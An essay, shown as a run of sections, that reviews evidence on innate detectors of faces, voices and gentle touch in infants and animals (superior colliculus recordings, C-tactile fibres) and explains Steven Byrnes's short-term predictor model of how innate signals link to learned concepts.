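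Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025), in *At First Sight*, repeated the experiment with a copy of the device, whose dots were 15 millimetres apart. By the same estimate, the patches would begin to merge once the tissue was about 37 millimetres thick, and the women they recruited had tissue 13 to 68 millimetres thick. They counted movements of the lens of the eye instead of head turns. In 17 fetuses at 37 weeks, the lens moved in 66% of trials with the face-like pattern and 52% with the inverted one. They found a similar gap at 26 and 31 weeks, but with only nine and eight fetuses, because they had to exclude more than half of those they recruited. They also couldn't tell which way the eyes moved, so the fetuses may have been reacting to the pattern without looking towards it. The repeat makes Reid's result more credible but doesn't establish what the fetuses could see.

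### Eye contact

A gaze detector would be more useful to a social drive than a face detector, because it could indicate that another person is paying attention to you. Teresa Farroni and colleagues tested for a gaze detector in *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002). They showed babies two to five days old two photographs of the same face, one looking straight at them and the other looking to the side. The babies looked longer at the face with the direct gaze.

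These babies had already spent days with adults who leaned over and looked into their eyes, so they may have learned to like it. None of the work described here includes an equivalent of the nine-minute test for gaze. The evidence for an innate gaze detector is therefore much weaker than the evidence for an innate face detector.

### Faces, or top-heavy patterns?

Some psychologists think newborns respond to properties that faces share with many other things. The oldest version of this idea is the linear systems model, which Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) set out in order to dispute it. Any black-and-white picture is the sum of many striped patterns, so the brightness I at a point x is

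I(x) = I₀ + Σ Aₖ cos(2πk·x + φₖ).

Here I₀ is the average brightness and k gives the width and tilt of a set of stripes. The amplitude Aₖ is their contrast, and the phase φₖ determines where the light and dark bars fall. According to the model, newborns' preferences depend only on the amplitudes. A face attracts them because it has strong contrast at the coarse scales they can see, and the positions of the eyes and mouth make no difference. Easterbrook and colleagues thought their results fitted this model.

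One way to test the model is to rotate a picture by 180 degrees. This replaces x with −x in the formula, which changes the phases but not the amplitudes. So the model predicts that newborns will be equally interested in three dots arranged like a face and the same dots upside down. Several laboratories have found that newborns prefer the face-like version, which the amplitudes alone can't explain.

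This test does not rule out a second explanation. Turati and colleagues (2002) found that the difference between the top and bottom of a pattern was crucial to newborns' preference. On this view, newborns look at anything with more in its upper half, and they look at faces only because a face has two eyes above one mouth.

Two studies suggest that newborns' interest in faces is more than a general preference for top-heavy patterns. Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) showed babies one to four days old patterns that slowly appeared and disappeared, and measured how strongly electrical activity at the scalp followed that rhythm. According to Ronga and colleagues, the response was stronger for face-like patterns but not for other top-heavy ones. In *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) found that newborns preferred an upright face only when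 its features were darker than their surroundings, as eye sockets and mouths usually are. A simple preference for top-heavy patterns should be just as strong for white features on black.

The contrast result is hard to reconcile with the fetal experiments, which used bright dots on a dark background. Reid and colleagues cite a computer model of fetal vision in which white dots on black produced the largest difference between patterns. The model shows that a visual system could work this way before birth, but it doesn't explain why newborns would then need the opposite contrast.

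Both sides can be partly right, because a filter for dark, top-heavy features on a pale oval would be a fairly good face detector in a baby's surroundings. Evolution only needed a filter that usually responded to faces, so the genome didn't have to contain anything like the concept of a face. An engineer would still need to know exactly which features trigger the filter, since a robot in a warehouse might encounter many top-heavy objects that babies never see.

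### Animals that have never seen a face

A common objection to newborn studies is that the babies have had hours of ordinary experience before the test. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, addressed this by testing newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. They gave chicks and human newborns the same choice between a face and visual noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Both species turned towards the face. This is good evidence that a brain can have an innate preference for faces. It is weaker evidence about where a human baby's preference comes from, because birds rely heavily on the optic tectum, their counterpart of the superior colliculus, for vision in general.

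Researchers have also raised monkeys without letting them see faces. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months with keepers who wore masks. When he then showed them photographs, they looked longer at both human and monkey faces than at other objects. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues got a different result in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017). Their three face-deprived macaques looked at hands more than faces. Brain scans showed that they had not developed face patches, the areas of temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces, although they did have patches for hands.

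The two studies conflict on what the monkeys looked at, but Arcaro's scans don't contradict Sugita, who didn't examine the cortex. Perhaps an innate preference exists but weakens if the animal never meets a face, so that it comes to watch whatever has mattered in its life, such as the hands that feed it. This guess would fit the decline in human babies, but it doesn't explain why the preference lasted for up to two years in Sugita's monkeys. Arcaro's result does show that the cortical face patches need experience, so anyone looking for an innate detector has to look elsewhere.

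### Face responses in the colliculus

Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons, of which 216 responded to the pictures. These neurons reacted sooner to three dark blobs on a bright oval than to any other picture, including photographs of faces. Blurring the pictures made no difference, as one would expect of a crude filter. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that the superior colliculus serves as an innate system for detecting faces.

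The most thorough recordings come from Richard Krauzlis's laboratory at the US National Eye Institute (Yu, Katz and colleagues, *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, 2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024). The researchers showed two adult macaques 150 images, 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the groups for contrast, size and coarseness of detail, so that these properties could not explain any stronger response to faces.

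Within 60 milliseconds of an image appearing, about half of the 222 neurons responded differently to different kinds of object, and nearly all of those responded most to faces. The face patches in temporal cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds. A simple classifier trained on the neurons' firing told faces from other images with 80% accuracy at 60 milliseconds and 92% at 100. The early signals separated upright from inverted faces with only 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

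To test which route carried the face signal, the researchers next injected the LGN with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. This cut off the visual cortex but left the direct fibres from the eye to the colliculus intact. If those fibres carried the face signal, it should have survived. Instead, responses to every kind of image largely disappeared in the 114 neurons they recorded. Katz and colleagues found the same in 182 neurons with still, moving and approaching objects. The neurons still fired when the monkeys moved their eyes spontaneously, so the drug hadn't simply disabled the colliculus.

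The signal therefore seems to travel from the eye to the LGN, then to the primary visual cortex and down to the colliculus, within about 50 milliseconds. To check that this was plausible, Yu and colleagues built a simple computer model of the primary visual cortex from filters that detect edges of different sizes and angles. A classifier using the filters' output also recognised faces with about 80% accuracy, while a model of the LGN did much worse. In *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, an article in The Transmitter, Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, said it was some of the strongest evidence yet that face detection uses an additional pathway.

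These results make a purely subcortical face detector in the colliculus unlikely, at least in adult macaques, though the direct fibres might do more in a newborn. The results also don't show where the brain separates faces from other things, because the drug removed nearly all visual responses. The visual cortex might do the sorting, or it might supply ordinary signals about edges that the colliculus combines into a face filter.

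Byrnes's theory could still be mostly right if the second possibility is true, even though he counts the visual cortex as learning tissue and a detector that takes input from it would not be separate from what the animal learns. The primary visual cortex is an orderly map of the visual field in every monkey, and its neurons respond to edges at particular places and angles. The genome could plausibly wire the colliculus to read such a map, but it could never specify which neurons represent Xiu. If the detector does depend on the cortex, abnormal vision early in life might leave it faulty.

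Researchers also disagree about how specialised the colliculus is. *Saccadic “inhibition” unveils the late influence of image content on oculomotor programming* cites Bogadhi and Hafed's finding that neurons in the colliculus respond more to objects than to visual noise, and suggests that the colliculus may detect objects in general. This fits the later part of the response in Krauzlis's recordings, when neurons responded to fruit and tools about as often as to faces, but it fits the first 60 milliseconds much less well.

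The colliculus may also distinguish some facial expressions. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) reported in a conference abstract, *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, that 10 to 15% of colliculus neurons changed their firing with expression at around 50 milliseconds, mostly for threat or fear. They knew of no earlier direct evidence from neurons that the colliculus processes expressions, although its supposed route to the amygdala had been prominent for years. Their September preprint, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, describes two largely separate groups of neurons, a fast one for threat and a slower one for fear.

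### Testing a claimed detector

Speed is the easiest property to measure. A response at 50 milliseconds shows that the signal didn't come from the face patches, but it could still have passed through other parts of the cortex. Before the LGN experiment, many people would have taken such a fast response as evidence for the direct route, so a tester should ask for an experiment that blocks the route through the cortex.

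Recordings from adult animals can't show that a detector is innate, however fast it responds. Yu and colleagues say only that their circuit could explain newborns' interest in faces if it has similar properties at birth. The obvious next step is to record from the colliculus of newborn monkeys, or of monkeys like Sugita's and Arcaro's that have never seen a face. If neurons in these animals responded to faces, that would be much stronger evidence for an innate detector than any measurement of looking time.

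A detector's accuracy in experiments can be misleading because faces are less common in life. Suppose that 5 of every 100 objects that appear at the edge of vision are faces, and that a detector is right 80% of the time for both faces and non-faces. It will detect 4 of the 5 faces but also fire at 19 of the other 95 objects, so only 4 of its 23 detections will be correct. Even at 92% accuracy, fewer than two in five detections would be correct. That might be good enough for turning the eyes, but it would be a poor basis for giving rewards. Tests should also include hard cases, such as top-heavy objects, inverted faces, faces with reversed contrast and faces in profile. A real innate filter should keep making the same mistakes after the animal has learned what the objects are.

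A detector can affect a social drive only if its output reaches the circuits behind that drive. Byrnes suggests finding the face-detecting neurons, tracing where they send their signals, and studying each target in turn. His best guess for the target that matters is a small group of cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. So far, the evidence links the superior colliculus to the cortex instead. In *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex* (2025), Yu, Katz and Krauzlis report that silencing the colliculus made neurons in a cortical face patch less selective for faces, especially between 70 and 140 milliseconds. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit*, Krauzlis says he suspects that the circuit drives the development of more advanced face recognition. The circuit could play both roles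 without connecting to any social drive.

If a connection to the hypothalamus exists, silencing the detector should weaken an animal's innate reaction to the sight of another animal, but not its reaction to a call or a touch. Byrnes expects hearing and touch to have their own detectors, partly because blind people seem to him to have normal social intuitions.

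## Finding the innate detectors of voices and touch

Voices are harder to study than faces because babies can hear their mothers for about three months before birth, whereas a nine-minute-old baby has never seen a face. An early response to a voice is therefore weak evidence that the response is innate.

### What babies learn in the womb

Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer (1980) let ten newborns choose between recordings of their mother and of another woman reading aloud. Babies pause between bursts of sucking. For some, a short pause turned on the mother's voice and a long one the stranger's, and for the rest it was the reverse. The babies adjusted their pauses to hear their mother more often. Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015), in *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*, point out that the babies had spent at most 12 hours with her since birth, which suggests that they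 had learned her voice in the womb.

Spence and Freeman (1996), in *Newborn Infants Prefer the Maternal Low-Pass Filtered Voice*, tested this by imitating what a fetus hears. The mother's body muffles high-pitched sounds but slightly strengthens the lowest parts of her voice, so the researchers filtered out most sound above 500 hertz, which removed the words and left the melody and rhythm. Sixteen newborns turned on their mother's muffled voice 30 times on average and a stranger's 22 times. Whispers lack the low frequencies that reach the womb, and the newborns showed no preference when the women whispered, although newborns can hear whispers and tell two whisperers apart.

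Other preferences reflect what the baby has heard. Newborns prefer a rhyme that their mother recited during pregnancy, even when another woman recites it. They can tell their father's voice from another man's but don't prefer it. According to *The Roots of Bilingualism in Newborns*, babies whose mothers spoke only English during pregnancy preferred English to Tagalog, while babies whose mothers spoke both languages liked them equally.

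Earlier brain recordings had shown that newborns can recognise their mother's voice from the single word "baby". But when Moon and colleagues let 36 newborns suck to hear that word, they sucked 28.7 times a minute to hear their mother and 27.0 times to hear a stranger, which was not a significant difference. To design a reward function, we need to know what the baby wants to hear, so a brain response showing that it recognises a voice isn't enough.

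The genome can't contain the sound of a particular mother's voice, but it might contain a rule that whichever voice the fetus hears most often becomes rewarding, similar to imprinting in chicks. Even a response to the species' own call that looks innate can depend on experience. Spence and Freeman cite Gilbert Gottlieb's finding that wood ducklings approach their species' maternal call only if they have heard their own peeping inside the egg. An engineer who copied the duckling's wiring would also have to supply the peeping for the detector to work.

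### Speech and other voices

Babies might also be born with a filter for voices in general. *When do babies develop a love of speech?* (2006) describes an experiment by Athena Vouloumanos and colleagues in which 20 newborns sucked about 15% more to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds that closely resembled it. *Speech Perception in Infancy* (Werker and Gervain, 2013) includes this preference among the abilities that prepare babies for language.

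But newborns may not be attracted to speech specifically. *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech* (Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues, 2010) found that 30 newborns had no preference for speech over rhesus monkey calls. Newborns also prefer monkey calls to synthetic sounds, and by three months infants prefer speech to monkey calls.

*Developmental origins of natural sound perception* notes that speech and monkey calls are both harmonic. A woman's voice with a base pitch of 220 hertz also contains tones at 440, 660 and 880 hertz, and a fairly simple circuit could detect this regular spacing. Harmonics can't be the only cue, though, at least in older infants. In *Birdsong fails to support object categorization in human infants*, lemur calls helped three- and four-month-olds group objects into categories as much as their native language did, but birdsong did not help.

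The monkey result could reflect an innate filter, since no fetus in these studies had heard a macaque. But a baby who has listened to its mother for three months could also have learned to like harmonic sounds and then generalised to monkeys. The sucking experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

Brain imaging hasn't settled the question either. Cristia, Minagawa and Dupoux (2014), in *Responses to Vocalizations and Auditory Controls in the Human Newborn Brain*, used near-infrared light to measure blood flow in the cortex of 40 newborns. The cortex responded to sound, but its responses to speech, human emotional sounds, macaque calls and scrambled sounds did not differ reliably. The signals were weak, so the study could have missed a real difference. *Neural specialization for speech in the first months of life* reports that the cortex of infants aged one to four months does respond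 selectively to speech. The sequence resembles Morton and Johnson's account of face perception, in which a crude preference comes first and a more precise, learned one later.

### Crying, screams and laughter

A detector for emotional sounds would be more useful to a compassion circuit, because it could indicate how another person feels. In *Sensitivity to vocal emotions emerges in newborns at 37 weeks gestational age*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) played happy and neutral two-syllable sounds to 120 sleeping newborns within a day of birth. They measured how much the brain's electrical response changed when a happy sound interrupted a series of neutral ones. The change was under 1 microvolt in babies born at 35 or 36 weeks and over 5 microvolts in those born at 37 weeks or later. Matched non-vocal sounds produced little change at any age.

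Such a sudden jump looks more like maturation than gradual learning, though each weekly group had only 20 babies. The babies born later had also heard more speech in the womb, and the control sounds lacked the bursts of energy that consonants produce. Hou and colleagues say they can't rule out prenatal learning.

In 1971 Marvin Simner reported that three-day-olds cried more in response to another newborn's cry than to white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. Other researchers have since repeated the basic finding. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* summarises some of these experiments, in which newborns also cried sooner in response to another newborn's cry than to a recording of their own. A fixed filter would have trouble telling the two apart, so this part of the response probably depends on the baby having learned its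 own cry.

Ted Ruffman and colleagues object that crying may just be an unpleasant noise. They showed two-year-olds videos of a crying baby and of a calm baby paired with white noise acoustically matched to crying. The toddlers had similar, slightly negative reactions to both.

Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, tried to answer this objection with 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the United Kingdom. The infants heard crying, laughing, babbling and an artificial siren whose loudness rose and fell like crying. A thermal camera measured the temperature of their noses, which changes with emotional arousal. Crying and laughing both changed nose temperature more than the siren did, and crying produced stronger behavioural reactions than laughing or the siren. Infants therefore respond to more than a sound's unpleasantness. But they have had ten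 months to learn what crying means, so the result is weak evidence about whether the response is innate.

Adults respond quickly to babies' cries. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* reports that cortical activity in adults without children differed between infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds. In *Sex-Specific Automatic Responses to Infant Cries*, infant cries made a hand muscle easier to activate after 100 milliseconds in ten women but not in ten men. These experiments show that the reaction is automatic, but it may not be innate, because people can also learn automatic reactions.

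Screams may be easier for a simple circuit to detect. Luc Arnal and colleagues (2015) found that the loudness of a scream fluctuates between about 30 and 150 times a second, which makes it sound rough. Ordinary speech has little of this roughness, but alarms have a lot, and listeners found rougher screams more frightening. A roughness detector would be simple to build, but it would also respond to smoke alarms.

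There is less evidence for an innate laughter detector. The infants in Vreden's study responded to laughter. However, ABC News' *Babies Spot Human Speech at 5 Months* describes an experiment in which five-month-olds matched speech to human faces and monkey calls to monkey faces, but failed to match laughter to human faces. Babies might be born laughing at the right moments and still have to learn what other people's laughter means.

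### What the midbrain can do with sound

Byrnes expects the innate calculations on sound to take place in the inferior colliculus, just below the superior colliculus. Nearly all signals from the ears pass through it on their way to the cortex. Its neurons respond to fairly simple properties such as pitch, duration and changes in loudness. Evolution could plausibly have built a filter for roughness or harmonics from these responses. But recognising Xiu's voice, or the insult in Rita's polite remark, requires learning and almost certainly the cortex.

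The periaqueductal gray, a nearby part of the midbrain, helps control urgent behaviour such as defence and maternal care. Stimulating it makes many animals produce natural-sounding calls. In *Ready for action*, Parsons, Young and colleagues (2013) recorded from it in four adults whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to treat chronic pain. The patients heard babies crying, laughing and babbling, along with synthetic sounds of similar loudness, rhythm and frequency range. Activity began to differ between the baby sounds and the synthetic sounds after 49 milliseconds. Three of the patients also heard distressed adults, cats and dogs, and their activity for those sounds differed from their activity for the baby sounds after 86 milliseconds. Electrodes in the same three patients' sensory thalamus showed no such differences.

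Parsons and colleagues suggest that the periaqueductal gray prepares adults to look after a baby. The evidence is intriguing but thin. They tested for a difference at nearly 500 time points in the first 200 milliseconds, using a 1% threshold for each, so a few would probably cross it by chance. The patients had also heard babies before, so the response may have been learned. And a difference at 49 milliseconds doesn't rule out a role for the cortex, because sound reaches the human auditory cortex in roughly 20. The equivalent of Krauzlis's experiment with faces would be to silence the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex, and see whether the midbrain still distinguishes one call from another.

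### Slow touch, from skin to brain

For touch, researchers know much more about the detector itself. C-tactile fibres are thin nerve fibres, most abundant in hairy skin, that respond to gentle stroking. *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations* gives their force threshold as 0.3 to 2.5 millinewtons, about the weight of 30 to 250 milligrams. When an experimenter stroked the skin with a fingertip, single fibres peaked at 52 to 78 impulses a second. Pain fibres have higher thresholds and respond to a soft brush with a few impulses at most.

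The fibres fire fastest when something strokes the skin at 1 to 10 centimetres a second. People's ratings of pleasantness have a similar peak, at around 3 centimetres a second, and roughly follow the curve

P(v) = P₀ − c[log₁₀(v/v₀)]²,

where v is the speed, v₀ is the best speed, P₀ is the rating at that speed, and c determines how sharply ratings fall on either side. With v₀ at 3, the curve predicts equal drops at 0.3 and 30 centimetres a second, because each differs from 3 by a factor of ten. *Touch Satiety* notes that the firing of the faster touch fibres doesn't correlate with pleasantness. Its experiments also found that people hardly tire of being stroked. After 40 repetitions, their liking for the best speed had fallen only slightly.

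Rochelle Ackerley and colleagues (2014) found that C-tactile fibres also respond best to a probe at about 32°C, the usual temperature of skin, and less to cooler or warmer ones. Together, these response properties make the fibres a reasonable filter for another person's caress. However, the fibres carry signals at only about a metre a second, so signals from a stroke on the forearm take more than half a second to reach the spinal cord, while those in the fast fibres arrive almost at once.

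The fibres connect to neurons in the outer layers of the spinal cord's dorsal horn. For years the standard account was that the signal then crosses the cord and travels up the spinothalamic tract, along with pain and temperature signals, to the thalamus and the posterior insula, a region of cortex that represents the state of the body. *Feel-Good Requirements*, a review for robot designers, cites brain scans in which the posterior insula responded more to stroking at 3 centimetres a second than at 30. But Andrew Marshall and colleagues (2019) studied patients whose surgeons had cut the spinothalamic tract on one side to relieve cancer pain. The patients lost pain and temperature sensation on the affected side, yet stroking felt as pleasant as before, so the signal must have at least one other route to the brain.

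### Switching the neurons on and off in mice

Mouse experiments can test causes more directly. Sophia Vrontou and colleagues (2013), in David Anderson's laboratory, found that skin neurons with the receptor MRGPRB4 responded to stroking but not to pinching. When the researchers activated these neurons with a drug, mice came to prefer the chamber where this had happened, which suggests that the activation was rewarding.

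Leah Elias and colleagues (2023) activated neurons of the same lineage by shining light on the backs of female mice. This released dopamine, produced a similar preference for the place, and made the mice lower their backs as females do when mating. Females without these neurons fought off males and released less dopamine when males mounted them.

Benlong Liu and colleagues (2022) identified neurons in the spinal cord that have a receptor for a signalling molecule called PROK2. Normal mice learned to prefer a place where an experimenter had stroked them, but mice without these neurons, or whose sensory neurons couldn't make PROK2, did not. The altered mice still reacted normally to pain and itch, but they coped worse with stress and were less sociable. Seungwon Choi and colleagues (2020) traced another group of spinal touch neurons to the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. Mice sought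 or avoided stimulation of this pathway depending on how strong the stimulation was.

This is much better evidence for an innate social detector than anything known about voices. It shows that particular neurons in the skin and spinal cord contribute to reward, and the brainstem route fits Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. The mice had grown up with mothers that licked them, so the experiments don't prove that the reward is unlearned, though the mating posture is harder to explain by learning. Researchers have also linked touch to relief from isolation in mice, through circuits in the hypothalamus.

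### When one kind of fibre is missing

A few people have lost their fast touch fibres to disease but still have their slow C-tactile fibres. Håkan Olausson and colleagues (2002) found that one such patient could feel a soft brush on her forearm as faint, pleasant pressure. The brushing activated her insula but not the areas of cortex that normally map touch. *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value* (Pawling, Cannon and colleagues, 2017) describes such patients' sensations as rather vague. C-tactile fibres alone evidently don't produce the full experience of a caress.

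India Morrison and colleagues (2011) studied the opposite case, a group of Swedish patients with an inherited shortage of thin fibres. The patients found slow stroking less pleasant than other people did, and their ratings didn't show the usual peak at medium speeds. Thin fibres also carry pain and temperature, so these senses were unusual in the patients too, but the result supports the idea that C-tactile fibres contribute to the pleasantness of stroking.

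The palm complicates this account because it has few C-tactile fibres. In *Touch perceptions across skin sites*, people still rated medium speeds as pleasant on the palm, and the only difference was that their ratings didn't drop at high speeds. *The rubber hand illusion evaluated using different stimulation modalities* found no significant difference in pleasantness between hairy and hairless skin. Perhaps people learn from strokes on the arm what a caress feels like, and then enjoy the same pattern on the palm. Sailer, Hausmann and Croy (2020) also caution in *Pleasantness Only?* that C-tactile firing doesn't always go with pleasantness.

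How a caress feels also depends on who seems to be giving it. In a study by Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2012), a woman caressed heterosexual men's legs while the men watched a video that appeared to show either a man or a woman doing it. The men found the caress less pleasant when they believed a man was touching them, and even the primary touch area of their cortex responded differently. A fixed rule that slow stroking is good can't explain this. Byrnes's theory can, because in it innate signals compete with learned predictions, but so could a theory in which the response is almost entirely learned.

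C-tactile fibres are also poor at detecting people. They respond to a brush as readily as to a hand, and *Feel-Good Requirements* uses the stroking speeds that they respond to most strongly as a target for machines. The brain would have to combine the fibres' signal with other evidence to tell that somebody is there.

The table lists the candidates. Except for the fibres themselves, the pathways are proposals.

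| Trigger | Pathway | Evidence in humans that the detector is innate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-like sound | Ear to inferior colliculus? | Moderate for a preference at birth, weak for its being unlearned | Monkey calls |
| Happy tone of voice | Unknown; response recorded at the scalp | Weak: appears at 37 weeks, but prenatal learning is possible | None established |
| Baby's cry | Ear to midbrain, perhaps through cortex | Moderate for newborns' crying, weak for the midbrain response | Perhaps other unpleasant noises |
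| Scream | Ear to inferior colliculus? | Weak: a simple acoustic cue exists, but there are no newborn tests | Alarms |
| Laughter | Unknown | Very weak: responses at 10 months, failed matching at 5 months | None established |
| Slow, gentle, skin-warm stroking | C-tactile fibres to spinal cord, then brainstem or insula | Strong for the fibres, moderate for innate pleasure | Soft brushes, robots |

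## Linking innate signals to learned ideas

A face detector can turn your eyes towards Xiu when she walks in, but it can't respond to her name on your phone or to the memory of something she said last week. People still react to both. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that learned components in the brain predict innate signals from whatever the cortex is representing, and that these predictions can trigger the innate reactions.

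### The short-term predictor

He calls these components short-term predictors and introduces them with an example from golf. Suppose someone shouts "Fore!" and half a second later a ball hits you in the face. If this happens often, you start to flinch at the shout. The predictor behind the flinch has inputs for anything that might be relevant, such as the sound of the shout, the sight of a swinging club and the knowledge that you are on a golf course. Its output is a command to flinch. When something hits your face, the predictor receives a teaching signal indicating that you should have flinched a moment earlier.

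Byrnes describes the learning in words. In the simplest formula that fits his description, the output y is a weighted sum of the inputs,

y(t) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(t),

where xᵢ is the activity of input i and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. The teaching signal s arrives a short time τ later, perhaps 0.3 seconds, and each connection then changes by

Δwᵢ = η[s(t + τ) − y(t)]xᵢ(t).

The part in square brackets is the error, and the learning rate η sets the size of each correction. A connection changes only if its input was active and the prediction was wrong. The predictor needs much less trial and error than it would with a reward, because this signal shows what the output should have been rather than only that things had gone badly.

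The genome only has to supply a teaching signal and a large bundle of connections from the cortex. Error correction then finds the useful connections, so the genome doesn't have to identify any of the inputs. Byrnes applies this to the social attention reflex, his name for the innate reaction to noticing another person. A predictor that learns from this reflex would come to respond to Xiu's name, or just to the thought of her.

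A learned predictor can't make you flinch until you've been hit at least once. A hardwired circuit that reacts to any rapidly growing blob in the visual field would work from birth, but it could never learn that a particular cave has a low ceiling. Byrnes thinks brains use both. A predictor also needs an innate signal to learn from, and Rita's polite insult still doesn't provide one.

### How a prediction triggers the reaction

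In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that circuits in the Steering Subsystem switch between two modes. In "defer-to-predictor mode", the circuit uses the predictor's output as the command. In "override mode", it ignores the predictor because better evidence is available. For example, an animal usually makes as much digestive enzyme as the predictor suggests. If the animal is already eating and has too little enzyme, the circuit increases production. If the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has arrived, the circuit stops production.

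The same arrangement would explain why your heart speeds up when a friend says there is a spider behind you. Your brainstem hasn't detected a spider, but it also has no evidence against one, so the predictor's output is enough to cause the reaction.

The command also returns to the predictor as its teaching signal. As long as the situation stays the same and the circuit defers, s equals y, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Only overrides teach the predictor anything. If the situation changes, the newer prediction corrects the older one:

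Δwᵢ = η[y(t + τ) − y(t)]xᵢ(t).

This is close to temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. Textbook versions estimate the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain comes closer to predicting the next override, partly because stubbing a toe doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards if it hurt for 40 seconds instead of 20.

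Byrnes applies the model to a story from the psychiatrist David Burns's schooldays. Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly felt fine, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. On Byrnes's interpretation, the predictor kept signalling fear and the brainstem kept following that signal, until an innate circuit overrode it because nothing was happening. The resulting error retrained the predictor. Byrnes admits that this is "speculation piled on top of speculation", and many other theories also predict that fear fades with exposure.

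### Attention and the learning rate

The formula strengthens whichever inputs are active, even those unrelated to the danger. In an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that he is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when his brainstem detects a spider at the edge of his vision. If the predictor learned at that moment, it would connect the spider reaction to Taylor Swift.

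He proposes that the Steering Subsystem has two ways to prevent this. The first is involuntary attention. During a daydream, the higher visual areas of the cortex can represent a dress or a stage while the eyes point at a swamp. When the brainstem detects a spider, it turns the eyes towards it and forces those areas to represent what the eyes are seeing, which ends the daydream. The second is control of the learning rate, which the Steering Subsystem can reduce to zero when the cortex is representing the wrong thing.

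Many people feel that they still see the room while they daydream. Byrnes replies that gaps in attention lasting a fraction of a second are hard to notice, and points to experiments in which people miss large changes in front of them.

A predictor with two inputs, "spider" and "daydream", can show what difference attention makes. Both connections start at zero, η is 0.5, and the teaching signal is 1 whenever the brainstem detects a spider. These numbers are only for illustration. The table shows the connections after three spider detections.

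| What the cortex represents when the predictor learns | "Spider" connection | "Daydream" connection |
|---|---|---|
| Only the daydream (no attention shift) | 0 | 0.875 |
| Only the spider (complete shift) | 0.875 | 0 |
| The spider, with the daydream at one-fifth strength | 0.855 | 0.171 |

Without the shift, the person would feel jumpy at the next daydream and feel nothing when told there was a spider in the bath. Even a partial shift prevents most of this.

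Timing also matters because the formula pairs the teaching signal with what the cortex was representing 0.3 seconds earlier, which could still be the daydream if the signal arrives too soon. Keeping the learning rate at zero until attention has moved would solve this. Byrnes dropped the example when he revised the article in May 2026, saying that he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly. He still thinks the problem is real and that the brain solves it partly through a brief pause in the firing of cells in the striatum that release the signalling molecule acetylcholine.

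The earlier version also switches off the predictor's learning during imagination. Suppose the person later imagines a spider three times, and each time the brainstem overrides the alarm because there is no spider. If learning stayed on, the connection would fall from 0.875 to 0.109, and the person would lose a useful fear just by imagining spiders. Switching learning off keeps the connection at 0.875. But therapists treat some fears by asking patients to imagine what frightens them, which is hard to reconcile with a learning rate of exactly zero.

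### Would everything nearby become frightening?

A critic objected that attention isn't selective enough. When someone sees a spider in a dark corner, their cortex may also be representing the corner, a bystander and the fabric of their own shirt, so all of these should become frightening too. Byrnes replied that attention shifts perhaps ten times a second, and that the orienting reflex makes sure the person is thinking mainly about the spider when the predictor learns.

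The critic then asked about a spider that lands on an old exercise bike in a basement. The person has to look at the bike to see the spider, yet nobody expects to be afraid of exercise bikes afterwards. Byrnes conceded that his first reply was wrong for such cases. He now thinks the person learns something about the bike, but usually too little to notice.

To see how this could work, suppose the formula has four equally active inputs: exercise bikes in general, this bike, this basement and this lighting. With η at 0.2, one spider raises each connection from 0 to 0.2. The same bike in the same setting would then produce a reaction of 0.8, but a bike in a gym would produce only 0.2. Three uneventful encounters with bikes in different places would reduce the gym reaction to about 0.1. If spiders instead jumped out of five bikes in five unrelated places, the connection for exercise bikes in general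 would reach 0.67, and the person would probably notice the fear.

This answer is reasonable, but it uses repetition to explain much of what Byrnes had first attributed to attention. He says it matches his own experience, which is weak evidence for an effect that people supposedly can't feel. A better test would measure whether someone's palms sweat slightly more at the sight of an exercise bike after a single scare.

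### Finding the concept for a feeling

Byrnes's theory of social instincts depends on a kind of short-term predictor he calls an interoceptive concept finder. Interoception is the sensing of one's own bodily state. Byrnes counts pain, temperature and the gentle touch that C-tactile fibres detect as interoception, because the skin is an organ and these senses monitor its condition.

As the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, it builds concepts for feelings, such as being worked up or sleepy. Like its concepts of people, these have no labels that the Steering Subsystem could read.

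To build a concept finder for bodily arousal, the genome connects a predictor to the areas of cortex that contain feeling-concepts. The teaching signal is the body's actual level of arousal, which the Steering Subsystem already tracks, and the learning rate is zero except when the person is paying attention to their own body. The predictor learns which feeling-concepts go with high arousal, and its output shows the Steering Subsystem how much arousal the active concepts imply. The person doesn't need a word for arousal, and Byrnes thinks some cultures probably have no such concept.

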